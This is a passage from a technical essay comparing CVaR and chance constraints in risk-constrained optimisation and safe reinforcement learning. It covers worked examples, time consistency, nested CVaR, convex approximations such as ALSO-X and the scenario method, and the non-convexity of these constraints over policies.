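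An agent can also exploit a chance constraint before anything goes wrong. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro study an investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth, subject to a limit α on the probability of ending below a fixed floor. Under the best strategy, the investor behaves like someone with no constraint in good market states and buys enough protection to finish exactly at the floor in middling ones. The investor buys no protection against the worst states, which have a total probability of exactly α, because that protection is the most expensive.

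The investor pays for protection in the middling states by having less in every other state. When a large loss occurs, it is therefore larger than it would have been with no risk constraint. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead, which is similar to limiting CVaR. Losses are then smaller than those of an unconstrained investor, and for reasonable parameter values the expected loss under the VaR constraint can be several times larger than under their alternative. Their model assumes an idealised market where the investor can insure against any state at a known price. Few robots have such fine control over the states in which they fail, although a learning agent with many actions may have more of this control than its designer wants.

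Defenders of the chance constraint reply that these problems come from a badly specified task. If the episode ends at the first failure, the agent has no later opportunity to rush. This answers the objection completely when failure is final, as when a drone crashes, but less well when the robot keeps operating. An agent whose simulated episodes end at an accident never learns what to do after one, and a real robot that has just hit something still has to get out of the road. Ending the episode at the first failure also doesn't solve the problem for Basak and Shapiro's investor, whose losses count only at the end.

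A more general remedy is to add a second constraint, that at most 0.1% of episodes may cost more than 100. In the example, this gives 0.08q ≤ 0.001, or q ≤ 0.0125, the same limit that CVaR gave. Both constraints use the same running total of cost, so the state needs no further variable. But the agent is again free to do anything once its total has passed 100, so the designer may want more limits at 200 and 500. For each limit, the designer must judge how much worse the larger overrun is. A designer who sets enough of them has built a scale of severity by hand, which the chance constraint was supposed to avoid.

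### Does harm have a scale?

CVaR requires a meaningful numerical scale for severity. As the example of impact speed and impact energy showed, the same policy can be acceptable on one reasonable scale and unacceptable on another. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge this requirement and start by assuming that all costs are sums of money. That assumption suits repairs, fuel and insurance claims. It suits injuries less well, and many robot cost functions, such as squared distance from a planned path, have no natural price.

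CVaR adds nothing to a chance constraint if the cost records only whether a violation occurred, not how severe it was. Brudermüller, Berger and colleagues (2025) show this in *CC-VPSTO*, a paper on robot motion planning, using a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. As long as violations are rarer than α, CVaR is the violation probability divided by α. Requiring CVaR ≤ m, for some limit m below 1, is then the same as requiring the violation probability to be at most αm. With α = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the CVaR constraint is a chance constraint at 5%, which a designer could have imposed directly.

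The best answer to the objection is that a chance constraint also uses a scale, which assigns 0 to every cost up to the budget and 1 to every cost above it. This scale is very crude for most kinds of damage. A designer who is sure that a cost of 1,000 is worse than a cost of 30, but not sure how much worse, will usually do better with a rough estimate than by treating them as equal. The designer can also cap the cost at some level if all outcomes beyond it seem equally bad. This answer fails when the budget marks a point of no return, because the crude scale is then correct.

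Majumdar and Pavone also see a difficulty in applying their axioms to low-level control. A humanoid robot might incur one cost for tilting its torso and another for looking away from its target. Because the robot cannot control its torso and gaze as two separate tasks, it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean, and the reasoning behind subadditivity no longer clearly applies. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether such tasks need different axioms.

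### Relying on the extreme tail

CVaR can depend heavily on rare events that a test is likely to miss. Suppose a policy has a one-in-10,000 chance of costing a million and otherwise costs nothing. At α = 0.05 its CVaR is 2,000, far above a budget of 25. A test of 1,000 episodes would miss the disaster about 90% of the time, and the estimated CVaR would then be 0, so the policy would wrongly appear to meet the budget. The same test would put the violation probability at 0 instead of 0.0001, but both values are far below 0.05, so the verdict on the chance constraint would still be correct.

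Supporters of CVaR can answer that the loss of a million can still occur whether or not the constraint depends on it. An accurate estimate of the violation probability is of little use if the damage is what matters. This is a fair point about what to care about, but it does not help the inspector, who has to approve a policy using the available data.

A known upper limit on the episode cost helps more. If no episode can cost more than M, then outcomes missing from the data, with a total probability of at most p, can add at most pM/α to CVaR. In the 1,000-step running tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, for example, M is 1,000. About 3,000 episodes without an overrun are enough to be 95% sure that overruns have a probability of at most 0.001. At α = 0.05, these unseen overruns could still add 20 to CVaR, which is most of a budget of 25. The estimate is usable, but the inspector needs many more episodes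 than one might expect. (The number of samples that learning requires is a separate matter.)

CVaR also offers some protection against errors in the model of the environment. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) imagine an adversary who changes the transition probabilities at each step to make the expected cost as high as possible. The only restriction is that no complete trajectory may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. They show that the highest expected cost the adversary can achieve equals the CVaR of the original cost.

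Under Policy 1 with α = 0.1, the adversary can make each trajectory up to ten times as likely, so the accident probability rises from 0.08 to 0.8. The mean cost becomes 0.8 × 30 = 24, which is the CVaR in the earlier table. A policy that meets the CVaR constraint therefore keeps its mean cost within budget even if the designer has underestimated the probability of every accident by a factor of ten.

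The restriction applies to the trajectory as a whole, so the adversary cannot make the worst happen at every step. Doubling the probability of a bad transition at each of four steps would multiply the probability of the trajectory by 16, which exceeds the limit of 10. This makes the guarantee much less pessimistic than one that lets the model be wrong by a fixed factor at every step. But the guarantee covers only outcomes that have positive probability in the model. An accident that the designer never thought of has probability zero, and multiplying that by 10 still gives it no weight.

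### More frequent but milder overruns

Because CVaR averages over bad outcomes, an agent can sometimes meet the constraint by making overruns more common. Let d = 25 and α = 0.1 again, and suppose a policy costs 200 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR is 40, so it fails. The agent could switch to a policy that costs 26 with probability 0.09 and 0 otherwise, which has a CVaR of 23.4 and passes. Overruns would then be four and a half times as frequent, so the CVaR constraint would have made the agent less safe if crossing the budget means a crash.

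This exchange is limited because the CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint at the same d and α, so overruns can never become more frequent than α. A designer who wants them rarer can add a chance constraint with a smaller α. If cost measures damage, the exchange is worthwhile, since the mean cost falls from 4 to 2.34 and the largest loss from 200 to 26.

The limit exists only when CVaR is a constraint. An agent that minimises CVaR, as in much of the literature, would choose a cost of 26 in every episode over a cost of 200 in one episode out of 50, because the first has a CVaR of 26 and the second has a CVaR of 40.

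### Plans that look wrong from the middle

Some criticisms of CVaR also apply to chance constraints. Both constraints concern the whole episode as seen from its start, so an agent that reconsiders its plan halfway may prefer a different one, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

Suppose an agent with d = 25 and α = 0.1 faces an 8% risk of an accident costing 30 in the first half of an episode. If it avoids the accident and then applies the constraint afresh to the rest of the episode, another 8% risk of the same accident is acceptable under either constraint. An agent that always reasoned this way, and took no more risks after an accident, would have an accident in 15.4% of its episodes (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.08). Its CVaR would be 30, and it would violate both constraints although every decision looked acceptable when the agent made it.

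To meet the original chance constraint, the agent has to remember how much of the permitted 10% risk it has already used. The first half used 8%, and the remaining 2% has to cover the 92% of episodes that reach the second half safely, so the agent can accept a risk of only 2.2% there. If the first half had carried a 5% risk, it could accept 5.3%. This seems odd, because in both cases the agent is in the same place with the same cost so far, and the only difference is the probability of an accident that did not happen. Majumdar and Pavone argue that a robot's decisions should not depend on scenarios that it knows can no longer occur, but both constraints allow this dependence.

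CVaR has a further problem that chance constraints do not share. Suppose a robot is sent at random to one of two districts, with equal probability. In the quiet district, an episode costs 250 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. In the busy district, it always costs 25. At α = 0.1, CVaR is exactly 25 in each district, so the robot meets a budget of 25 wherever it goes. But before it knows its district,

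CVaR = (0.005 × 250 + 0.095 × 25) / 0.1 = 36.25

and it fails. Within the quiet district, the rare disaster shares the worst 10% with episodes that cost nothing. Across both districts, it shares the worst 10% with episodes that cost 25. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example, in which a decision-maker rejects a plan at the start that would look acceptable at the next step whatever happened. With a chance constraint this is impossible. If the probability of exceeding d is at most α in every district, then it is also at most α on average.

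The usual remedy is to apply the risk measure one step at a time. At the last step, the agent computes the CVaR of the final cost. At the step before, it adds the current cost and takes the CVaR of the result, and so on back to the start:

risk = c₀ + CVaR(c₁ + CVaR(c₂ + …))

This is nested CVaR, while the CVaR of the total episode cost is static CVaR. Nested measures are time-consistent, and Majumdar and Pavone report that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. They recommend it for sequential decisions but acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret.

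That is a serious drawback for a safety requirement. Suppose each of ten steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.1, and let α = 0.1. The CVaR of each step is 1, so nested CVaR is 10, which is the total cost only if every step goes wrong, an event with probability one in ten billion. Static CVaR, the average over the worst 10% of episodes, is about 2.85. Nested CVaR can also be too low. In the example with two districts it is 25, because the risk is 25 in either district, but the worst tenth of episodes cost 36.25 on average. A limit on nested CVaR therefore does not guarantee the same limit on the average cost of the worst episodes.

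Whether the inconsistency matters depends on who checks the plan and when. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, give intermediate monitoring as one reason why risk over several periods differs from risk over one. If a supervisor checks a bank every month, the bank needs a risk measure that makes sense every month. An inspector who counts a fleet's accidents over a year doesn't need this, and an allowance shared among all episodes is reasonable for that purpose. The agent only has to keep to its original plan, which it can do if the state includes the cost so far.

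### A recursion for static CVaR

An agent can keep to its plan more easily if it can compute the plan step by step, and the minimisation formula for CVaR helps with this. Once the threshold ν is fixed, the agent only has to limit the expected excess of its total cost over ν, which is an ordinary expected-cost problem on the augmented state. This problem is also time-consistent, so an agent that never revises ν has no reason to depart from its plan.

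In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott used this idea to solve the static CVaR problem exactly. Their method counts the excess only at the end of the episode, so an agent that learns by trial and error gets no feedback until then, and in a problem with no end it never gets any. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) shows that the only bounded solution under the method's Bellman operator assigns zero to every state. A Bellman operator is the rule that updates the value of each state from the values of its possible successors. The 2011 operator sets a state's value to the discounted expected value of the next state, with no reward added. Bäuerle and Ott avoided the zero solution by allowing only a narrow class of unbounded functions, but it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that class.

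Muni and colleagues spread the excess over the steps at which it arises. Let z be the part of the threshold that is left, which is negative once the agent has gone past it. Stated for costs, the penalty for a step that costs c is the increase in the excess:

penalty = (c − z)⁺ − (−z)⁺

With a threshold of 25, an accident that costs 30 brings a penalty of 5 and leaves z at −5. If the agent then rushes at a cost of 100, the excess rises from 5 to 105, so the penalty is 100. The two penalties add up to 105, the amount by which the total cost of 130 exceeds the threshold. Under a chance constraint with the same budget, the agent would receive one fixed penalty at the accident and none for the rush, so the two agents behave differently once they are over budget.

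With the discount factor γ included, the value of being in state s with z left is

v(s, z) = max over a of { −penalty + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′, (z − c)/γ) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Dividing by γ keeps z in the same units as the discounted costs still to come. Muni and colleagues prove that each update shrinks the distance between any two bounded value functions by at least the factor γ. Repeated updates therefore converge to the correct answer from any bounded starting point, including a table of zeros.

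They also prove that z needs to cover only a limited range. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.95, the range is from −20 to 20. They round z to a grid within this range, and the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. One run of the algorithm gives the values for every starting z, and choosing the best z for a given α is then a simple search over one number. A designer can therefore compare α = 0.05 with α = 0.01 without training the agent again.

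The new operator replaces a recursion that had looked more convenient. Chow, Tamar and colleagues built that recursion by letting the tail level change from step to step, in the same paper that linked CVaR to model errors. The decomposition behind it is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, but Muni and colleagues report that later work showed it can fail to find the best policy. The result about model errors does not depend on this recursion.

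Muni and colleagues maximise the CVaR of the agent's return and have no separate safety cost. To use their penalty in a constrained problem, a designer would subtract a weighted version of it from the reward, then search for a weight and a threshold that satisfy the constraint. Their convergence proof covers the calculation for a fixed weight and threshold, but not the search for them.

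## The case for CVaR as a convex stand-in for the chance constraint

People who hold the third view care only about how often the cost exceeds the budget, but they impose the stricter CVaR constraint because it often makes the problem far easier to optimise.

The argument comes from ordinary optimisation, which has no time steps or policy. Someone chooses a list of numbers x once, such as the amounts to invest in various assets. A random scenario ξ then occurs, and the cost is C(x, ξ). *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) gave the argument its standard form.

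The cost is assumed to be convex in the decision x for every scenario. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. When a convex objective is minimised over a convex set, any decision that is better than all its neighbours is the best overall, so an algorithm that keeps making small improvements cannot get stuck at a poor decision.

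### Why a chance constraint is hard to optimise

The feasible set of a chance constraint may not be convex, even if the cost is convex in every scenario. Suppose x is a single number and there are two equally likely scenarios, with costs x + 1 and 1 − x. The budget is 0 and α = 0.5, so at least one cost must be 0 or less, which requires x ≤ −1 or x ≥ 1. This set is not convex because −1 and 1 are feasible but their midpoint, 0, has a cost of 1 in both scenarios.

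The number of pieces can grow very quickly. With 100 equally likely scenarios and α = 0.05, the cost may exceed the budget in any five scenarios, which can be chosen in about 75 million ways. Each choice leaves a convex set of decisions, and the feasible set is the union of these sets. Geng and Xie's (2019) review, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, lists the general problem as NP-hard. Xie (2017), in *Relaxations and Approximations of Chance Constrained Stochastic Programs*, proves that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best one in general. Any fast substitute, including CVaR, must therefore do badly on some problems.

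Even checking whether a given decision satisfies the constraint can be hard. Nemirovski and Shapiro cite a result by Khachiyan about a cost that is a weighted sum of random numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1. The violation probability is then the volume that a plane cuts off from a box. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute this volume to within an error δ in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and ln(1/δ). The feasible set in this example is convex for any α below 0.5, so the difficulty doesn't come from the set being split into separate pieces.

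Khachiyan's result matters mainly when α is tiny. Simulation can estimate a probability near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.001 from about 47,500 samples, however many dimensions there are. But each further decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples. So a designer can usually check a decision by simulation when α = 0.05, but usually not when α = 0.000001.

The feasible set is convex in some special cases. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe a large family, due to Prékopa, in which the logarithm of the probability density is concave, as it is for normal, exponential and uniform distributions. The feasible set is then convex if the acceptable pairs of decision and scenario form a convex set. Lagoa, Li and Sznaier proved a similar result for linear constraints with random coefficients when the density is also symmetric and α is below 0.5. Khachiyan's example belongs to this second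 group, so the probability can be hard to compute even when the feasible set is convex.

Nemirovski and Shapiro knew of only one case in which a linear constraint with random coefficients is both convex and easy to compute. The coefficients must come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, whose density depends only on the distance from its centre, possibly after stretching and shifting. The normal distribution is the main example. At α = 0.05, the chance constraint is then

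mean of C + 1.645 × standard deviation of C ≤ d

When the cost is linear in x, its standard deviation is a convex function of x, so standard software can solve the chance-constrained problem exactly. The CVaR constraint has the same form, with 2.063 in place of 1.645. Hong, Hu and Zhang (2014) point out in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Approximation to Value-at-Risk Constrained Programs* that using a convex approximation when the original problem is already convex does not take advantage of that convexity.

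### From a step function to CVaR

Let Z = C − d be the overrun, which is negative when the cost is within budget. The violation probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 when Z is positive and 0 otherwise. Because the step function is not convex, Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex function ψ that lies on or above it everywhere. They require ψ to be nonnegative and nondecreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for z > 0.

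Dividing Z by a positive scale t does not change its sign, so for every t > 0

P(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z/t)]

If the right-hand side is at most α for some t, the chance constraint holds. Multiplying this condition by t gives

t · E[ψ(Z/t)] − αt ≤ 0

The multiplication makes the left-hand side jointly convex in x and t, so an optimiser can search for the best decision and scale at the same time.

A lower ψ gives a tighter bound, and it is easy to find the lowest. Let a be the slope of ψ just to the right of zero. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az. It is also nonnegative, so ψ(z) is at least the positive part of 1 + az. (If a were 0, ψ would be at least 1 everywhere and the bound would be useless.) Changing a has the same effect as changing t, which is free anyway, so we can set a = 1. The best choice is therefore

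ψ(z) = [1 + z]⁺

This function is 0 up to z = −1 and then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 at z = 0. Substituting it into the condition gives

E[(Z + t)⁺] − αt ≤ 0

Now replace Z by C − d, write ν for d − t, and divide by α:

ν + E[(C − ν)⁺] / α ≤ d

The left-hand side is the expression we minimized over ν to define CVaR. The scale t is the budget minus the threshold ν.

The first policy in the opening comparison shows how the scale t affects the bound on the violation probability. Its cost is 30 with probability 0.08 and zero otherwise, with d = 25 and α = 0.1, so Z is 5 or −25. With t = 10 the bound is 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.12, which is above α. With t = 25 it is 0.08 × 1.2 = 0.096, so the policy passes. With t = 50 the bound rises to 0.548, because episodes with no cost also contribute to it. The second policy, whose bad cost is 40, fails because its best bound is 0.128.

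### Why the stand-in is safe and convex

There is also a short direct proof that the CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint. Suppose CVaR ≤ d, and let ν be a threshold that attains the minimum. Then

E[(C − ν)⁺] ≤ α(d − ν)

The left-hand side cannot be negative, so ν ≤ d. Whenever C exceeds d, it exceeds ν by more than d − ν, so the left-hand side is at least (d − ν) · P(C > d). If ν < d, dividing by d − ν gives P(C > d) ≤ α. If ν = d, the expected excess over the budget is zero, so C exceeds d with probability zero. The proof needs only a finite mean and does not use convexity, so it also holds for policies.

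The convexity of CVaR in x depends on the cost C(x, ξ) being convex in x for each scenario. Under that assumption, C(x, ξ) − ν is convex in x and ν together, and it remains convex when we take the positive part, average over scenarios and add ν. Minimising over ν also preserves convexity, so CVaR is a convex function of x, and the decisions with CVaR ≤ d form a convex set.

With N equally likely scenarios, the constraint is simple to write down. Add one variable sᵢ for each scenario, require sᵢ ≥ 0 and sᵢ ≥ C(x, ξᵢ) − ν, and impose

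ν + (s₁ + … + s_N) / (αN) ≤ d

If the costs and the objective are linear in x, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve with many thousands of scenarios.

But a convex constraint can still be intractable. Nemirovski and Shapiro note that it is unclear how to compute the expected excess efficiently, even when the cost is a weighted sum of independent random variables with simple distributions. In *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, Nemirovski (2012) says that a closed formula seems to exist only when the distribution has a moderate number of known scenarios, and that simulation becomes impractical when α is very small. So although CVaR avoids a feasible set made of separate pieces, the contribution of rare events is still hard to compute.

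### In what sense CVaR is the tightest approximation

*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* shows that CVaR gives the least conservative constraint among those built from a function ψ in this way. Later papers often omit the restriction to constraints built this way. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) calls the CVaR constraint the "tightest convex inner approximation" of the chance constraint, and *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) makes a similar claim.

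CVaR is not literally always the tightest convex approximation of the chance constraint. With normally distributed coefficients and α below 0.5, the chance constraint is already convex, so it is its own tightest convex approximation, and the CVaR constraint is stricter.

The two-scenario example is even clearer. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average of the worst half of the outcomes, which here is the larger of the two costs:

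CVaR = max(1 + x, 1 − x) = 1 + |x|

The CVaR is never below 1, so no decision meets the budget of 0 and the CVaR constraint has an empty feasible set. Yet the chance constraint holds for every x ≥ 1 and every x ≤ −1. Each of these two rays is convex and is a better approximation than the empty set. Neither ray contains the other, so there is no single tightest convex approximation.

CVaR fails here because it treats the two scenarios alike. Under any method that does so, −x is feasible whenever x is. If the feasible set is also convex, it must then contain their midpoint, 0, which is over budget in both scenarios. Finding a solution requires allowing one of the scenarios to go over budget, and choosing which scenarios to allow over budget is what makes chance constraints hard.

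### What the alternatives gain

A small example helps compare CVaR with its alternatives. A utility wants to buy as little generating capacity as possible while keeping the probability of a shortfall at or below 0.2. Demand is 10 with probability 0.8, 20 with probability 0.1 and 80 with probability 0.1. The cost is demand minus capacity, and the budget is 0.

| Method | How it works | Capacity bought |
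|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | chooses which scenarios may fail | 10 |
| ALSO-X | lowers the spending limit until the chance constraint fails | 10 |
| Tuned CVaR | raises α in the CVaR constraint and checks the result | 18 |
| Sequential CVaR | corrects the CVaR constraint repeatedly | 20 |
| CVaR | averages the worst 20% of outcomes | 50 |
| Bernstein bound | uses an exponential function for ψ | about 71 |
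| Scenario method | covers every sampled demand | 80, almost always |

Someone who cares only about the probability should buy 10. The CVaR constraint requires buying 50, the average of 20 and 80, because CVaR depends on the size of the largest demand. If that demand were a million instead of 80, the CVaR constraint would require buying 500,010, although 10 would still be enough to satisfy the chance constraint.

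The Bernstein bound uses ψ(z) = eᶻ, which is greater than [1 + z]⁺ everywhere except at z = 0. Nemirovski and Shapiro recommend it because the exponential of a sum is a product. If the cost is a weighted sum of independent random factors, the expectation splits into one simple calculation per factor. This avoids simulation, and a tiny α takes no more work than a large one. However, the Bernstein constraint is at least as conservative as the CVaR constraint, since Hong and colleagues show that it can be derived from the CVaR constraint by bounding the excess from above. Nemirovski regards the need for independence as the main obstacle to using the bound, and describes a compromise that builds ψ from several exponentials so that it lies closer to [1 + z]⁺.

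**Scenario method.** The scenario method draws N random scenarios and requires the decision to stay within budget in all of them. It works for any distribution that one can sample from, and keeps the problem convex if the cost is convex. The question is how large N must be for the solution to satisfy the original chance constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a bound that, for 200 decision variables and α = δ = 0.01, comes to 285,063 samples. A later formula in Geng and Xie's review reduces this considerably:

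N ≥ (2/α) · (ln(1/δ) + n)

where n is the number of variables. In the same case it gives about 41,000. The number still grows in proportion to 1/α, and each additional sample can only make the decision more cautious. In the capacity example, the formula asks for 57 samples at δ = 0.01, and the demand of 80 is missing from all 57 only about once in 400 attempts.

Nemirovski and Shapiro compared the Bernstein and scenario methods by using each to maximise the profit that a portfolio of cash and 64 risky assets would reach with probability 0.95. They calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that no portfolio could achieve more than 7.99%. The Bernstein method achieved 5.86%, and the scenario method, with 14,684 samples, achieved 5.57%. Both methods were much too cautious, because in 10,000 simulations their portfolios missed the profit targets only 0.2% and 0.1% of the time, although 5% was allowed.

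Tuning easily removed most of this caution. Nemirovski and Shapiro raised α in the Bernstein constraint from 0.05 to 0.3, which increased the profit to 6.89%, and used simulation to confirm that the true violation probability was still within 0.05. Cutting the scenario method to 550 samples raised its profit to 6.74%. They did not test CVaR, but the same adjustment works for it as long as the permitted violation probability is large enough to check by simulation. In the capacity example, even α = 1 in the CVaR constraint is safe. CVaR is then the mean demand, 18, and the probability of a shortfall is still only 0.2. A designer who uses CVaR purely as a stand-in has no reason to keep its α equal to the permitted violation probability if a larger value passes the simulation test.

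**Mixed-integer programs.** A mixed-integer program solves the sampled problem exactly. It has a variable zᵢ for each scenario that must be 0 or 1, and it requires

C(x, ξᵢ) − d ≤ M · zᵢ

where M is a number larger than any possible overrun. Setting zᵢ = 1 lets scenario i exceed the budget, and at most αN of these variables may equal 1. The solver has to search over which scenarios to give up on, and a large M makes the search slow, because allowing fractional values of zᵢ then says little about the true optimum. Hong and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred samples in 2014 and expected difficulty at 10,000. Researchers have since found stronger formulations for problems with special structure. *Event Constrained Programming* describes the trade-off from the other side: CVaR needs no such variables, but often gives a much worse objective value than the exact formulation. For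 a small problem, then, there is little reason to use a stand-in.

**Sequential CVaR.** Hong and colleagues start from the CVaR solution and improve it. The function [1 + z]⁺ keeps rising to the right of zero, while the step function stays at 1. Subtracting the extra rise gives the violation probability exactly, provided that the cost has no probability of landing exactly on the budget:

P(Z > 0) = inf over t > 0 of { E[(Z + t)⁺] − E[Z⁺] } / t

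The CVaR constraint leaves out E[Z⁺], the expected overrun, which makes CVaR sensitive to severity. That sensitivity is useful for limiting damage, but it is a source of approximation error when CVaR stands in for the chance constraint.

Restoring the E[Z⁺] term would make the constraint nonconvex, because it would then contain the difference of two convex functions. Hong and colleagues instead subtract the tangent to E[Z⁺] at the current decision. The tangent is never above the function, so the constraint remains safe, and the new problem is convex. They solve it, take a new tangent at the solution and repeat. Every decision in this sequence satisfies the chance constraint, and the objective never gets worse.

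In the capacity example, the first correction lowers the purchase from 50 to 20. The method then stalls because demand equals 20 with positive probability, which violates the assumption about landing exactly on the budget. When the assumptions hold, the method either reaches the global optimum or approaches a decision whose violation probability is exactly α. The latter may not be optimal, though Hong and colleagues report that it often was in their experiments. In one of their portfolio problems, with 50 assets and α = 0.05, replacing the chance constraint with CVaR lowered the best expected return from 46.7% to 23.2%.

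*Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) instead multiplies the overrun in each scenario by its own positive number. This does not change which scenarios have an overrun, so the chance constraint is unaffected, but CVaR can fall a long way. Under stated conditions, the right multipliers give the scaled CVaR problem the same optimal value as the chance-constrained one. One condition is that the probability of a violation is strictly below α. The capacity example fails this condition because a purchase of 10 leaves a shortfall with probability exactly 0.2, and scaling cannot bring the purchase below 20. The paper also proves that solving the scaled problem is NP-hard, so the difficulty now lies in choosing the multipliers.

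The method with the strongest guarantee relative to CVaR is ALSO-X, which Jiang and Xie (2020) analyse in *ALSO-X and ALSO-X+*. It sets a limit on the objective, here the amount spent, and finds the decision within that limit that has the smallest expected overrun. If this decision satisfies the chance constraint, the method lowers the limit; otherwise it raises it. It halves the search interval each time, so it soon finds the lowest limit that works. In the capacity example, spending up to the limit always minimises the expected overrun, so the method lowers the limit to 10.

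Jiang and Xie prove that ALSO-X never gives a worse objective value than CVaR when the costs and the set of available decisions are convex. Roughly, for any limit on the objective value, if the decision with the smallest expected overrun within that limit breaks the chance constraint, then no decision within the limit can meet the CVaR constraint. In their tests, ALSO-X consistently found better solutions than CVaR on both linear and nonlinear problems. It usually took longer on the linear ones, because it has to solve a series of linear problems, but it was faster on the nonlinear ones. An earlier version of ALSO-X by Ahmed, Luedtke, Song and Xie came within 4% of the optimum on all of its test problems.

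ALSO-X can still miss the optimum. Jiang and Xie give a convex problem with three scenarios where the best value is 1/2 but ALSO-X returns 2/3, which is no better than CVaR. The failure depends on how the solver breaks a tie, because at a limit of 1/2, all decisions on a line segment have the same expected overrun, but only its endpoints satisfy the chance constraint.

The guarantee also fails when the decision is a choice among separate options. Another of Jiang and Xie's examples has two options, four equally likely scenarios and α = 0.5. Option 0 exceeds the budget by 50 in one scenario and is 99 below it in the other three. Option 1 exceeds the budget by 1 or 2 in all four scenarios. The expected overrun is 12.5 for option 0 and 1.75 for option 1, so ALSO-X always picks option 1 and finds no feasible decision. The CVaR of the overrun for option 0 is (50 − 99)/2 = −24.5, so CVaR correctly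 accepts it.

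## Does the convexity advantage survive when the decision is a policy?

The convexity advantage mostly does not survive when the decision is a policy. The case for CVaR as the convex option assumes that averaging two decisions averages their costs in every scenario. This is true of a portfolio, since an investor who puts half the money in each of two funds bears half of each loss, but it is usually not true of policies. An agent that picks one of two policies at random at the start and follows it throughout averages the two cost distributions, not the costs themselves. Under this kind of averaging, the chance constraint is linear, while the CVaR constraint may not be convex.

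*Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, by Křetínský and Meggendorfer, explains how Markov decision processes differ from finance. In finance, the decision changes the portfolio but not the market, whereas in a Markov decision process the cost function is fixed and the decision changes the random process that generates the costs.

### Averaging costs and mixing policies

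Let d = 25 and α = 0.1. Policy A costs 25 in every episode. Policy B costs 50 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. Both have a CVaR of 25, so both meet the CVaR constraint.

Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between A and B. The episode costs 50 with probability 0.025, 25 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so

CVaR = (0.025 × 50 + 0.075 × 25) / 0.1 = 31.25

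The mixture fails the CVaR constraint although A and B both satisfy it. Its violation probability is 0.025, halfway between 0 for A and 0.05 for B.

An investor who held half of A and half of B would instead pay 37.5 with probability 0.05 and 12.5 otherwise. The CVaR of that cost is still 25, as convexity guarantees. VaR has no such guarantee, as we saw in the earlier example of two robots that fail independently.

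The minimisation formula shows why mixing raises CVaR. For a fixed threshold ν, the expression ν + E[(C − ν)⁺]/α depends on the policy only through an expected value, so its value for a mixture is the average of its values for the two policies.

| Threshold ν | Policy A | Policy B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 25 | 137.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 37.5 | 31.25 |

The best threshold is 25 for A and 0 for B, but the mixture has to use one threshold for both. In general, CVaR is a minimum of linear functions of the distribution, so it is concave. The CVaR of a mixture is therefore never below the average of the separate CVaRs, and it equals that average if the two policies share a best threshold. Policies 1 and 2 in the opening comparison share the threshold 0, so drawing policy 1 with probability 7/8 and policy 2 otherwise gives a CVaR of exactly 25.

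Even a little mixing can affect CVaR. If the agent follows A in one episode out of 19 and B in the rest, CVaR is about 36.8, the highest value for any mixture of the two.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer note that CVaR, unlike expectation and VaR, is not linear when an agent randomizes between strategies. Strictly, the violation probability is linear, not VaR itself. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2022) starts from the related observation that a large class of risk measures can be treated as functions on a space of distributions. CVaR belongs to this class because it depends only on the distribution of the cost.

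In practice, an inspector might certify two models of robot separately and then approve a fleet that contains both. If each model meets a chance constraint, so does the fleet, because its violation rate is an average of the two models' rates. But the fleet can violate a CVaR constraint that both models meet separately. Subadditivity does not prevent this, because it applies to the total cost of several robots, while the fleet's CVaR is calculated from the cost of one episode drawn at random from all of them.

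Because of concavity, a mixture of policies never has a lower CVaR than the best policy in it, so mixing cannot help when the only goal is to minimise CVaR. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) reaches this conclusion for the CVaR of an agent's return, and finds that a deterministic policy on the augmented state is optimal. Randomising becomes useful when the agent maximises reward under a CVaR limit, as in the mixture of policies 1 and 2 if policy 2 earns more.

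### Averaging the parameters of a policy

Deep learning algorithms search over the weights of a neural network, and averaging two sets of weights is also different from mixing two policies. A policy with one parameter is enough to show the problem.

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle in two moves. At each move it goes left with probability p and right otherwise, and it collides if the two moves differ. Always going left (p = 1) and always going right (p = 0) are both safe, but at p = 0.5 the robot collides half the time. The collision probability is 2p(1 − p), so a chance constraint with α = 0.1 allows only p below about 0.053 or above about 0.947.

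If a collision costs 50 and the budget is 25, the CVaR constraint also splits the feasible set in two, with p either below about 0.026 or above about 0.974. A tight enough limit on the mean cost does the same. So none of the three constraints (chance, CVaR and mean cost) is convex in general in the space of policy parameters.

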